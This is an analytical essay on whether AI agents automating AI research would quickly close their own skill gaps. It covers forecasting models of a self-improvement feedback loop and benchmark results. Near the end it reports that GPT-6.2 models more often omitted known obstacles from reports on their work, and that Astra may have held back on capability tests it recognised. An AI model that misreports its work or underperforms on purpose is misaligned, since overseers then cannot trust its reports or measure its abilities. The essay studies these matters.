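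In December Patel turned this into an objection to automated research. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Some advocates of short timelines had told him that this clumsy training only has to produce a superhuman AI researcher, and that a million copies of it would then discover how to learn efficiently. Patel found it implausible that this researcher would succeed at a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century "while not having the basic learning capabilities that children have".

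The claim that automating research already requires the missing skills is so far only an intuition, and it is easy to answer: designers don't need the abilities of the things they design, just as aircraft engineers don't need to be able to fly. But Patel could make a stronger argument, because a long research project requires learning on the job. What a researcher finds in March changes what they try in April. In his June essay, Patel mentions a coding agent that often undid an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. An agent that loses such reasons in the middle of a research project will repeat experiments and draw wrong conclusions, however well it writes code.

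Patel also argues that AI companies must expect models to go on learning poorly at work, because they train models to make slides as well as a consultant, a skill that automating AI research doesn't require. This is weak evidence, since customers pay for slides now, and a company that expected to automate research in three years would still want the revenue. Patel considers the reply that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than teaching it separately for every customer. He accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge particular to one company.

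Chen and colleagues summarise the sceptical position as of July 2026 more cautiously. Besides citing limits on self-training and computing power, sceptics point out that current systems lack research taste and problem selection, the skills most likely to drive a takeoff. This leaves open how soon ordinary progress will supply those skills.

### Comparing research with other jobs

Suppose AI research requires a skill at level R and another job requires it at level J. Agents must reach R through ordinary progress before they can automate research. If R is at least as high as J, they will by then already have enough of the skill for the other job, so automated research isn't needed to reach J. If R is lower than J, a gap remains that faster research could help close.

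Nobody has measured R or J. The table gives rough estimates of how much of each skill the six phases of research require, and compares the highest requirement with that for running a small online shop or, for physical work, repairing factory machines.

| Skill gap | Decide | Design | Build | Run | Analyse | Communicate | R compared with J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research judgment | Much | Much | Little | Little | Much | Little | Higher |
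| Long-horizon coherence | Much | Some | Much | Much | Some | Some | About equal |
| Error recovery | Little | Some | Much | Much | Much | Little | Equal or higher |
| Learning on the job | Much | Much | Some | Some | Much | Some | Disputed |
| Computer use | Little | Little | Little | Some | Little | Little | Lower |
| Dealing with people | Some | Little | Little | Little | Little | Some | Lower |
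| Physical work | None | None | None | Little | None | None | Far lower |

The strong version holds only for some skills, including judgment, coherence and error recovery. An agent that does all of AI research already has these, so automated research can't be what supplies them. But it could do that research without being good at web errands, persuasion or physical work, because an AI researcher can work almost entirely through a terminal, never has to persuade a customer to drop a refund request, and can leave failed chips to human technicians.

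If agents take over only research engineering (the Build and Run phases), they need little research judgment. They still need a lot of coherence and error recovery, because a training run that goes wrong on the fourth day wastes all the work before it. So even this limited automation depends on ordinary progress to supply two of the skills that a self-sustaining agent needs.

The comparison simplifies by treating each skill as a single quantity. An agent that keeps track of a large codebase for weeks may still lose track of a shop's suppliers. If skills transfer this badly, gaps remain even where R is as high as J, and the strong version fails. But automated researchers would then have to close the gaps one job at a time. Kokotajlo and Lifland's two-month final step relies on good transfer, which would make the strong version true. It is therefore hard to argue both that the final step is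 short and that automated research plays a large role in closing the gaps.

The two sides disagree most about learning on the job. In a comment on Patel's June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, an *AI 2027* co-author gave even odds of human-like learning at work by the end of 2028, whereas Patel's date was 2032. The co-author expected a superhuman coder by about early 2028, after which research would go so fast that an advance otherwise due in 2032 would arrive within the same year. This assumes that R is lower than J. To support the assumption, the co-author described a crude substitute in which the company retrains its model every week, and later every day, on data from real work, and automated research then improves on this method.

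Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also commented, used estimates of computing power to argue for the same order. A lifetime of human learning takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and AI companies would soon be using 10²⁷ in a single training run, the equivalent of more than 3,000 lifetimes. A system that learned as efficiently as the best people, using a similar amount of computing power, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost immediately. He expected companies to automate AI research before they built such a system, by making up for poor learning with many practice environments and far more data than any person sees.

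Patel's best example partly supports them. In his December essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task. But an AI company has one main codebase, complete records of its experiments and a lot of money at stake, so custom training may well be a worthwhile substitute for the missing skills in its own research, which is the job that starts the loop.

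### Many cheap experiments in place of judgment

One reply to the objection is that agents could make up for poor judgment by testing more ideas. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works and one in fifty of an agent's does, the agent finds as many working ideas by running ten times as many experiments.

An agent that runs many more experiments also finds many more false successes. Suppose a researcher tests 100 ideas and an agent tests 1,000, and each set contains 20 that work. Each experiment detects a working idea 80% of the time and wrongly shows a useless one working 5% of the time. The researcher gets 16 real successes and 4 false ones. The agent gets 16 real successes and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its apparent successes are real. Repeating those 65 experiments would take little extra work and remove nearly all the false successes, if the errors were random.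 Repetition doesn't help when the code has an error or the measure of success is bad, because the same mistake produces the same result every time. So agents that lack research judgment would still need good error recovery.

Scale is another problem. Erdil thinks most of the important software innovations in AI work only with a lot of computing power and look useless in small tests. If so, thousands of small experiments would miss many of the ideas that matter most, and agents couldn't run thousands of large ones. The reply works best for tuning and for small efficiency gains, where a quick test predicts the full-scale result fairly well.

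### Human direction

Another reply is that humans can supply the judgment while agents do everything else, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for the superhuman coder. Agents would then need almost no research judgment, which removes the circularity for that skill. But relying on humans for it may also remove the speedup from automation.

The work that people still do at the old pace certainly limits the speed-up. More experiments also mean more results for people to interpret, so their share of the work may not shrink as fast as advocates hope. But a modest speed-up that starts early can help more than a large one that starts late. If agents did the engineering and this doubled the pace of research from the end of the first year, the gap that would need ten years of ordinary progress would close in five and a half.

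| Case | Years until the gap closes |
| --- | --- |
| No automated research, or research skills that take ten years themselves | 10 |
| Research goes ten times as fast once agents acquire research skills in year 6 | 6.4 |
| Humans direct, and research goes twice as fast from the end of year 1 | 5.5 |
| The same, and ten times as fast once agents acquire research skills | 3.9 |

The last case is the weak version with a shorter delay, because the faster research also brings the agents' research skills sooner. At the end of year 1 they still lack five years of progress, which takes two and a half years at the faster pace, so research becomes ten times as fast after 3.5 years.

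The numbers are invented, but they show that the claim can be true even if agents need human direction. The repair would take longer than months, though, at least until agents need no direction. The calculation also assumes that faster engineering speeds up work on this gap. If learning on the job requires a new idea that only people can have, agents would shorten the testing but not the wait for the idea.

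Chen and colleagues also concede, on the sceptics' behalf, that none of the theoretical limits they review restricts what AI systems can achieve by improving themselves against fixed measures while people set the direction. They think leading companies may already be working this way.

### Sub-problems that a program can score

Perhaps agents can avoid the need for judgment by working only on verifiable tasks. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an autonomous system that ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model, which is the training after the first pass over a large body of text. Over several weeks, with no human involved, it proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the runs, read the results and selected what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth of about 4,000. Partway through, it detected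 that its internal score was rising to record highs while its external score wasn't rising, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning.

That is good error recovery and sustained work over weeks, both of which the objection says agents lack. But people had chosen the objective and the range of changes the system could make. Chen and colleagues use the term "frame lock-in" for a loop that works honestly and steadily towards a goal that is no longer worth pursuing, a fault that the loop's own measurements can't reveal. Agents are also poor at judging whether a research proposal is sound, which is the part of choosing a direction that is easiest to score. In a benchmark of 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a leading conference, all twelve frontier models tested were too optimistic.

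For closing skill gaps, the choice of direction may matter less than this suggests. People already have a list of what agents do badly, and they can tell a system to get better at running a shop in one sentence. Scoring the results is harder, because a program can check a tax return or a shop's profits only after a long wait. Patel pointed out in the June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that an agent may have to work on a computer task for two hours before anyone can see whether it succeeded, which makes each lesson slow and expensive. For a shop, the wait would be months. Sub-problems therefore work well for short web errands, fairly well for persuasion, where sales or donations are easy to count, and poorly for coherence over long periods.

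### Faults and tooling

The remaining reply is that much AI progress requires little research taste. Engineers can find bugs in training code, improve the agent's harness and build better practice environments without deep insight into where the field should go.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu give the best support for this, though they use it for a different purpose. They think agents generalise poorly because of their training data, and that the learning algorithms are good enough. They say current practice environments often lack standard tools, so an agent can't, for example, search old messages in Slack, the workplace chat program. They argue that richer environments would produce more general skills, and eventually models that learn from experience at work. The three are founders of a company that sells such environments, so they have an interest in this diagnosis. If it is correct, though,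 building the environments is mostly software work, and AI agents that were competent research engineers could close several gaps long before they had the judgment of a good scientist, so R would be well below J.

Scoring is again the difficulty. Erdil and colleagues say that it is easy to check whether code passes a set of tests, and much harder to judge whether an agent has understood a customer who doesn't know exactly what they want. Somebody has to decide what a good outcome looks like, and writing a score that an agent can't satisfy in some useless way takes something close to judgment.

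Ideas that look simple in hindsight can also take years to get working. In the June essay, Patel notes that two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model that learned to reason from problems with checkable answers. That work took a great deal of engineering, debugging and discarding of alternatives, and agents good at engineering and debugging would have shortened it considerably. Harness improvements also help on their own. Chen and colleagues report a system in which a better search procedure made up for a smaller language model. But these gains run out, because a company can fix each bug only once and a better harness mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

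### What would settle the question

By late 2026 agents did much of the engineering in AI research but were still poor at a good deal of other work, so research engineering evidently doesn't require every missing skill. This is evidence against the strong version for engineering, but the strong version could still be true of research as a whole, since agents have so far done badly in trials with open-ended research questions.

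If the strong version is right, the first agents that can complete a whole research project without direction will also be able to do other remote work, such as running a shop or managing a client's accounts, after an ordinary introduction to the job. Until then, AI companies will make new discoveries at roughly the old pace, no matter how much of their code agents write.

The opposite finding would be that an AI company's research became several times as fast while its agents were still bad at some kind of work, and that the agents became good at it soon afterwards with little effort from the company's human researchers. All of this would be needed, because a gap may close quickly for other reasons, such as a much larger training run. Both sides expect agents to write a rising share of code, so that would not be evidence for either.

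The forecasts about learning on the job allow a more specific test. The *AI 2027* author who commented on Patel's essay put human-like learning less than a year after the superhuman coder. If a superhuman coder arrives and agents still forget what they learned on the job two or three years later, something other than a shortage of engineering was holding this skill back. If agents learn well on the job before research has sped up much, ordinary progress closed the gap. The same author thought the superhuman coder would arrive at about the same time as an agent able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, which Patel also expected around 2028. So even a believer in the feedback loop expected most of the improvement on web errands to come from ordinary progress.

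## What models of the feedback loop say about speed

The examples in the previous section assumed that agents would make research two or ten times as fast. Several economists and forecasters have tried to derive such figures with models, and their results bear on premise 2 (research speeds up greatly) and premise 4 (the gaps close quickly).

### The work that does not speed up

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, gives the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster. If a share p of the work is done s times as fast and the rest stays at the old speed, the whole is done 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

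Suppose writing code and running experiments take 70 of every 100 hours in a research project, and agents do this work 30 times as fast. Those 70 hours shrink to a little over 2, but the other 30 remain, so the project goes about 3.1 times as fast. If agents speed up 90 of the 100 hours by the same factor, the project goes about 7.7 times as fast.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | Speed of the whole if that share goes 30 times as fast | Speed of the whole if that share takes no time |
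| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 23 | 100 |

If the 30 hours that are not automated are research judgment, meaning choosing experiments and interpreting the results, then judgment takes up 93% of the time that remains after automation. Making the agents 60 times as fast as people would raise the overall speed only from 3.1 to 3.2 times, while halving the time spent on judgment would raise it to 5.8 times. A skill gap that needs ten years of ordinary research would close in a little over three years at 3.1 times the speed, and in about five months at 23 times.

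The calculation is probably too pessimistic because it treats the list of tasks as fixed. When engineering takes less effort, a team can also replace some judgment with extra experiments.

### The dispute over AI 2027

Steve Newman, who expects slower progress, used Amdahl's law to argue against Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers in his 2025 essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Those multipliers rise from 5 for a superhuman coder to 2,000 for superintelligence. Newman pointed out that the law often starts to limit further gains after engineers have made a system only twice as fast, and he called a multiplier of 2,000 "pricing to perfection". A comment in the thread *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* imagines an AI that is vastly superhuman at 150 of the activities in AI research, moderately superhuman at 40, and not much better than people at 10.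 If those 10 make up 1% of the work, research can go at most about 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They argued that AI could more than double progress by choosing much better experiments, because researchers would learn more from each one, even if implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that up. Newman replied that research consists of many different activities and that overall progress isn't simply the product of progress in each. He also thought that agents would learn to choose experiments well only some time after they could implement them. His second reply is stronger here, because agents that are only good engineers don't choose the experiments.

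In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt defended the multipliers. On his reading of the milestones, a superhuman coder has to beat research engineers at all engineering tasks, including any that would otherwise hold up the work, and a superhuman AI researcher has to do the same for research as a whole. Comments by the AI 2027 team seemed to support this reading. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once a milestone was reached.

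But broader milestones probably take longer to reach. Newman thought that a superhuman coder in this sense would be close to an AGI, and that people would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help. One of Lifland's arguments in defence of the multipliers, quoted in the follow-up, strengthens the circularity objection. He expects less jagged progress than Newman does, because a coding project that takes a person months offers few intermediate results that a program can check, so training an agent for it is about as hard as training it for vaguer work. If Lifland is right, ordinary progress will have closed many of the gaps in coherence and planning by the time a superhuman coder arrives, leaving less for automated research to fix.

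### Engineering without the rest of research

Amdahl's law accounts for hours of work but not for the chips that AI research needs to run experiments. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) models software progress as depending on both labor and computing power for experiments, with equal weight on each. In this formula, if all researchers thought four times as fast but had the same chips, progress would be twice as fast (4 to the power of 0.5).

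This formula gives a rough estimate for agents that take over only engineering. If engineering has a weight of 70% within research labor, which is a guess, making it 30 times as fast would make software progress about 3.3 times as fast (30 to the power of 0.35). Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing computing power, so overall AI progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. If engineering were all of research labor, overall progress would be 3.2 times as fast.

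Some forecasters who expected enormous speed-ups from full automation made the same argument in 2025 about agents that only do engineering. On these numbers, a gap that needs ten years of ordinary progress would still take three to five years to close, whereas some versions of the claim require it to close in a few months.

### Whether each doubling comes faster than the last

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation later, when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Their formula gives an initial speed-up in software progress of about 15 times. This is less than 30 × 30 because chips stay scarce and copies working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Surveys of researchers gave figures from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems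 would already have made some of the easy improvements.

After that, the pace of progress depends on whether better AI finds improvements faster than they become harder to find. Davidson and Houlden describe this with a number r, the returns to software research, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

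How quickly progress speeds up or slows down also depends on p, which measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden put p at 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers overnight makes progress only 1.23 times as fast. The last column of the table assumes r stays constant and starts from the median first speed-up of 8, which cuts the recent doubling time of three months to about 11 days.

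| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last, p = 0.3 | The same, if p were 1 | Time for ten doublings, p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.37 | 2.8 | 22 months |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 3.2 months |
| 3.6 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 2.1 months |

At the recent pace, ten doublings would take 30 months. At the median r of 1.2, the feedback itself adds very little speed. Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold but make progress only 1.4 times as fast as it was at the start, so nearly all the gain comes from the first speed-up. The feedback slows progress at the bottom of the range of r much more than it speeds it up at the top.

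The estimate of r has one measured starting point and several adjustments.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figure | Training for computer vision became twice as efficient 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better models | More efficient training also produces more capable models, which Davidson and Houlden count as a further gain | 2.8 |
| Later training and tools | Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding improve models further | 4 |
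| No growth in chips for experiments | Past researchers had more computing power each year | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of training | Each new scale used to bring new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Ideas getting harder to find | Returns will probably have fallen by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are much larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so the evidence leaves it unclear whether progress would speed up at all. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance of acceleration at about 60%. They also lower r as software approaches its physical limits, which they estimate are 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of progress.

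They conclude that more than three years of overall AI progress would probably (about 60%) fit into one year, and that there is about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. If they are right, a skill gap that needs three years of ordinary progress has a good chance of closing within a year. Those odds apply only once agents can do all of AI research, and only to gaps that general progress closes.

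### When the loop keeps itself going

Agents already do part of the research, which raises the question of whether the loop is strong enough yet to accelerate on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training chips. It models the loop with two production functions, which economists use to calculate output from inputs.

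- Human researchers and AI produce better algorithms, starting from the algorithms that exist already.
- Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together produce AI capabilities.

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. To measure how strong each link is, Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that 1% more of an input gives 0.5% more output. Acceleration sustains itself when

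(effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements) + (effect of AI capability on that rate) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1.

The first term is below 1 in most industries, because later improvements are harder to find. Suppose it is 0.5 and the two links of the AI loop are 0.3 and 1. The sum is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8, and growth slows down unless people add more researchers or chips. If AI became twice as useful for research, so that 0.3 became 0.6, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would speed up by itself.

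Because the two links multiply, the loop works only if better algorithms improve the abilities that research uses. An algorithm that makes agents much better at filling in web forms but no better at research adds nothing to the loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a version with two kinds of ability: narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms, and broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow abilities can accelerate while broad ones lag, for instance because data for the broad ones is scarce. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, with the fastest progress in tasks that a program can check. This counts against premise 3, since most of the skills on the list of gaps are broad.

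The models allow for spillovers. A narrow system aimed only at raising benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its own weights while in use. That would largely close the gap in learning on the job, and other gaps might then close too. This is possible, but a forecast that relies on it assumes a particular discovery will be made.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how close the loop is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. Every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires each extra point to raise research effort by at least 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

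Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift from AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift, which would mean that each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

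The conclusion is reasonable, but small changes to the inputs can reverse it. One estimate they list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% per point would be enough. If the true uplift were 2 instead of 4, each point would add only about 4%, which is below both thresholds. The 9% is also an average, so it doesn't show recent changes. If the uplift doubled from 2 to 4 over the last 4 of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19%. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

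### Chips, training runs and gains that run out

Davidson and Houlden use a formula in which extra labor always helps to some extent, even with the same chips. Its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1. If it were 0.5, with equal weights on labor and chips, unlimited labor would at most double research input. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when half the work is not sped up. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in the prices of labor and computing power, but their findings were inconclusive.

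People who doubt that chips are such a tight limit sometimes imagine a company with 30 times fewer researchers, who think 30 times more slowly. Davidson and Houlden suggest that anyone who expects this company to make much slower progress should also expect a large gain from 30 times more researchers thinking 30 times faster. But that inference isn't safe. With an elasticity of 0.5, the imaginary company would be about 450 times slower because it would have too few researchers to use its chips, while 900 times more labor would make research less than twice as fast because the extra researchers would have too few chips to work with.

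Training compute could also hold progress back. A study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and 1.5 times at small scale. In the extreme case, new algorithms help only if a company has enough chips to use them, so automated researchers' good ideas would have to wait for hardware. Another possible explanation is that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for different algorithms.

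Davidson and Houlden also tested how much the need to retrain models would slow progress. They required training runs to become half as long whenever software progress became twice as fast, so the company had to use part of each improvement to shorten runs instead of making better models. This changed their overall results by only a point or two, because shortening runs uses a small part of the improvements they expect.

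*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives the delay more weight. It uses a measure similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, calculated as gain times closure, divided by hardness. Gain is how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, closure is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and hardness is how much harder further progress becomes. The effects of one improvement grow over successive rounds if the result is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With a gain of 0.4, a closure of 0.5 and a hardness of 0.25, the result is 0.8 and the effects fade. Raising closure to 0.8 increases it to 1.28, and they grow.

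So a company could start the loop without smarter agents, by reviewing and using its agents' results better, whereas agents whose results often fail review keep closure low. More chips or researchers speed up progress without changing the number. The length of the development cycle limits growth too. If the number is 1.28 and systems come six months apart, the effect of an extra improvement doubles at best about every 17 months, however much a company spends. Burtsev also shows that hardness can rise until the loop stops amplifying, so a fast period may end before every gap has closed.

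Some gains come only once. If code uses a chip at half its capacity, perfect code can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a related reason. Suppose training spends half its computing power on each of two processes, and agents can improve only one of them. If that process comes to need 100 times less computing power, the total falls by only about half, and progress then stalls until somebody improves the other process. They mention a formal "apple-picking" model of this pattern by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which agents that optimise algorithms on their own may soon use up the easy gains and run into diminishing returns. Fixes to an agent's harness fit this pattern.

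### One number for many abilities

Most of these models represent AI capability as a single number. Davidson and Houlden state that they model only how good AI is at AI research, not specific capabilities. Burtsev tracks the falling cost of a fixed set of research tasks and warns that this isn't a universal measure of intelligence. The main model in Cunningham and colleagues works the same way, and even their version with narrow and broad abilities doesn't distinguish computer use from persuasion or coherence. The AI Futures Model separates coding from research taste, but both are research skills.

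A model that represents AI ability with a single number can't show that a particular weak skill catches up. If the number measures only research ability, the model doesn't cover skills such as running a shop. If it measures ability in general, the model assumes that every skill rises with it, which takes premise 3 for granted.

To predict when agents will close one skill gap, a forecaster would need to know how much of the work is software research and how much is something else, such as collecting data from customers or waiting for results. Newman similarly saw no way for a company to quickly improve an agent's answers on vague tasks if nobody could judge their quality, however fast its research went elsewhere.

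Suppose two skill gaps would each take ten years to close. For computer use, nine of those years go to software research and one to collecting recordings of people at work. For running a business over long periods, five go to research and five to waiting to see how the businesses turn out. If research goes 8 times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up, the first gap closes in about 2.1 years and the second in 5.6. If research goes 32 times as fast, the first takes 1.3 years and the second still takes 5.2.

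## Tests of whether agents can do AI research

Models of the feedback loop take agents' research ability as an input, and forecasters mostly have to guess its value. Researchers have also tried to measure it by giving agents pieces of AI research, or whole projects, and comparing the results with human work. Most of these tests cover research engineering, because a program can score it, and agents now do very well on them. But agents have done badly when experts closely graded their answers to open-ended research questions.

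### Agents start fast and people catch up

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, was one of the first careful comparisons of AI agents and human experts. It has seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as making a fine-tuning script run faster. A program scores each answer, and agents and experts work under the same time limits. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high.

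OpenAI saw the same pattern in 2025 with PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce recent machine-learning papers without the original code. On three of the papers, OpenAI compared its o1 model with people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field. o1 led for the first few hours but then hardly improved, and the people overtook it after about a day. After two days they scored 41% and o1 scored 27%.

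In both tests, agents produced working code faster than experts but made poor use of extra time. They were already good at a few hours of research engineering, but they could not stay coherent over longer tasks and recover from errors well enough to build on that early work.

Agents have since beaten people on much longer tasks, provided that a program scores the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases from 2026, including training a model about as capable as GPT-2 faster and finding better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one.

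The score probably explains part of this. An agent that gets a score after every attempt can forget why it made a change and still see whether the change helped. It can also go back to its best version without noticing on its own that something went wrong. These successes are therefore weaker evidence of coherence and error recovery than the length of the work suggests.

### The tests behind OpenAI's High rating

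OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement. No model OpenAI had previously released to the public had reached that level, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, didn't reach it.

The levels come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for rating dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 edition, a model is rated High if it has about the same effect, compared with 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Critical, the next level, requires either full automation of AI research or a lasting speed-up in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. High is close to the weaker reading of premise 1, that agents become competent research engineers who work under supervision. Critical is closer to premise 2, that research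 speeds up greatly. OpenAI could therefore rate Astra High without believing that research was going much faster.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on the card, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of five tests. The last column of the table lists what the people who set each test have already decided for the model.

| Test | What the model has to do | What people have settled |
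| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the cause of a failure from the code and logs of OpenAI's own experiments | That the experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output | Which calculation, and what output is correct |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a given accuracy | The target accuracy |
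| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained language model at one task through further training, with limited time and computing power | The task and the budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from machine-learning competitions and predict examples it hasn't seen | The data and the measure of success |

OpenAI calls the first two Initial Stage evaluations and the other three Secondary Stage evaluations. It has changed its choice of tests quickly. It has dropped three of the four tests listed in its late 2025 card for GPT-5.2, including PaperBench, and kept only a revised version of MLE-Bench.

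Mowshowitz calls the rise in the NanoGPT score "a huge jump" and takes it as a sign that AI quickly goes from barely useful to very useful on a task once it is good enough. He doesn't think the five tests alone give a great picture, but he thinks they are good enough alongside OpenAI's experience of using the model internally.

The model doesn't have to choose a research question in any of the tests. The debugging test comes closest to testing research judgment, since recognising a botched experiment is part of interpreting results. But the model knows from the start that the experiment failed. In real research, someone first has to suspect a fault, often when the result looks plausible, and a good debugger can still be bad at that.

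OpenAI also reports in the card that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that the company was still investigating why. Such omissions do no harm in the NanoGPT test, where timing the run reveals any failure, but they do a lot of harm when a researcher has to judge from an agent's report whether a method it tried is bad.

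GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz suspects it held back on the biological tests. If it did the same on the self-improvement tests, its scores there understate its ability, but nobody can tell from the scores whether it did.

Models of the feedback loop mostly represent AI ability as one number, but the comparison between Astra and Sol suggests that AI systems of nearly equal general ability can differ noticeably in their ability to do AI research. According to Mowshowitz, the two are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index but differ substantially on several other tests. The rating itself is weak evidence of a difference in research ability, because two systems with almost the same scores could fall on either side of a threshold.

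### How much a faster training script is worth

Anthropic has repeated a similar test on successive models. It gives the model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026, so the speed-up doubled about every eleven or twelve weeks. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* (2026) also reports the 52-fold figure, from Anthropic's post *When AI Builds Itself*. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, so within a year Claude went from doing less than a day's worth of human work to doing much more than that.

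That is strong evidence of progress in research engineering, but the 52-fold speedup doesn't measure uplift. Code that can run 52 times as fast must have started at under 2% of the speed the machine allowed. An AI company's production code is probably far less wasteful, because engineers have spent years on it. The speedups from successive models will also level off once Claude has found most of the waste, even if the models keep getting better.

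Results against code that others have already optimised are a better guide to whether agents can do AI research. Recursive Superintelligence, a company that builds automated research systems, tested its system on NanoChat Autoresearch, a task to train the best small language model on a small computing budget. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an error on unseen text of 0.9109 bits per byte, compared with 0.9372 for the previous best, which amounts to reaching the same quality 1.3 times as fast.

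A factor of 1.3 is small next to 52, but ten such gains in a row would multiply to almost 14. The value of automated engineering therefore depends on how many more gains are possible, which is also the uncertain part of Davidson and Houlden's estimate.

Recursive says it chose tasks with clear metrics, fairly low variance, and scoring programs that developers can protect against cheating. A task that lacks one of these is much harder to automate this way. For example, a small shop's profit is a clear metric, but it varies a lot from month to month for reasons unrelated to the shopkeeper.

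### Papers that passed peer review

Some developers have tested agents on open-ended research by having them write whole papers, which are then submitted to conferences. In 2025, the AI company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a leading conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. That year, a paper by Intology's Zochi system was accepted to the main track of a large conference on language research, though people helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers.

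Kirgis and colleagues think these results prove little, because conference review is noisy. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, twice had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if NeurIPS had repeated the review.

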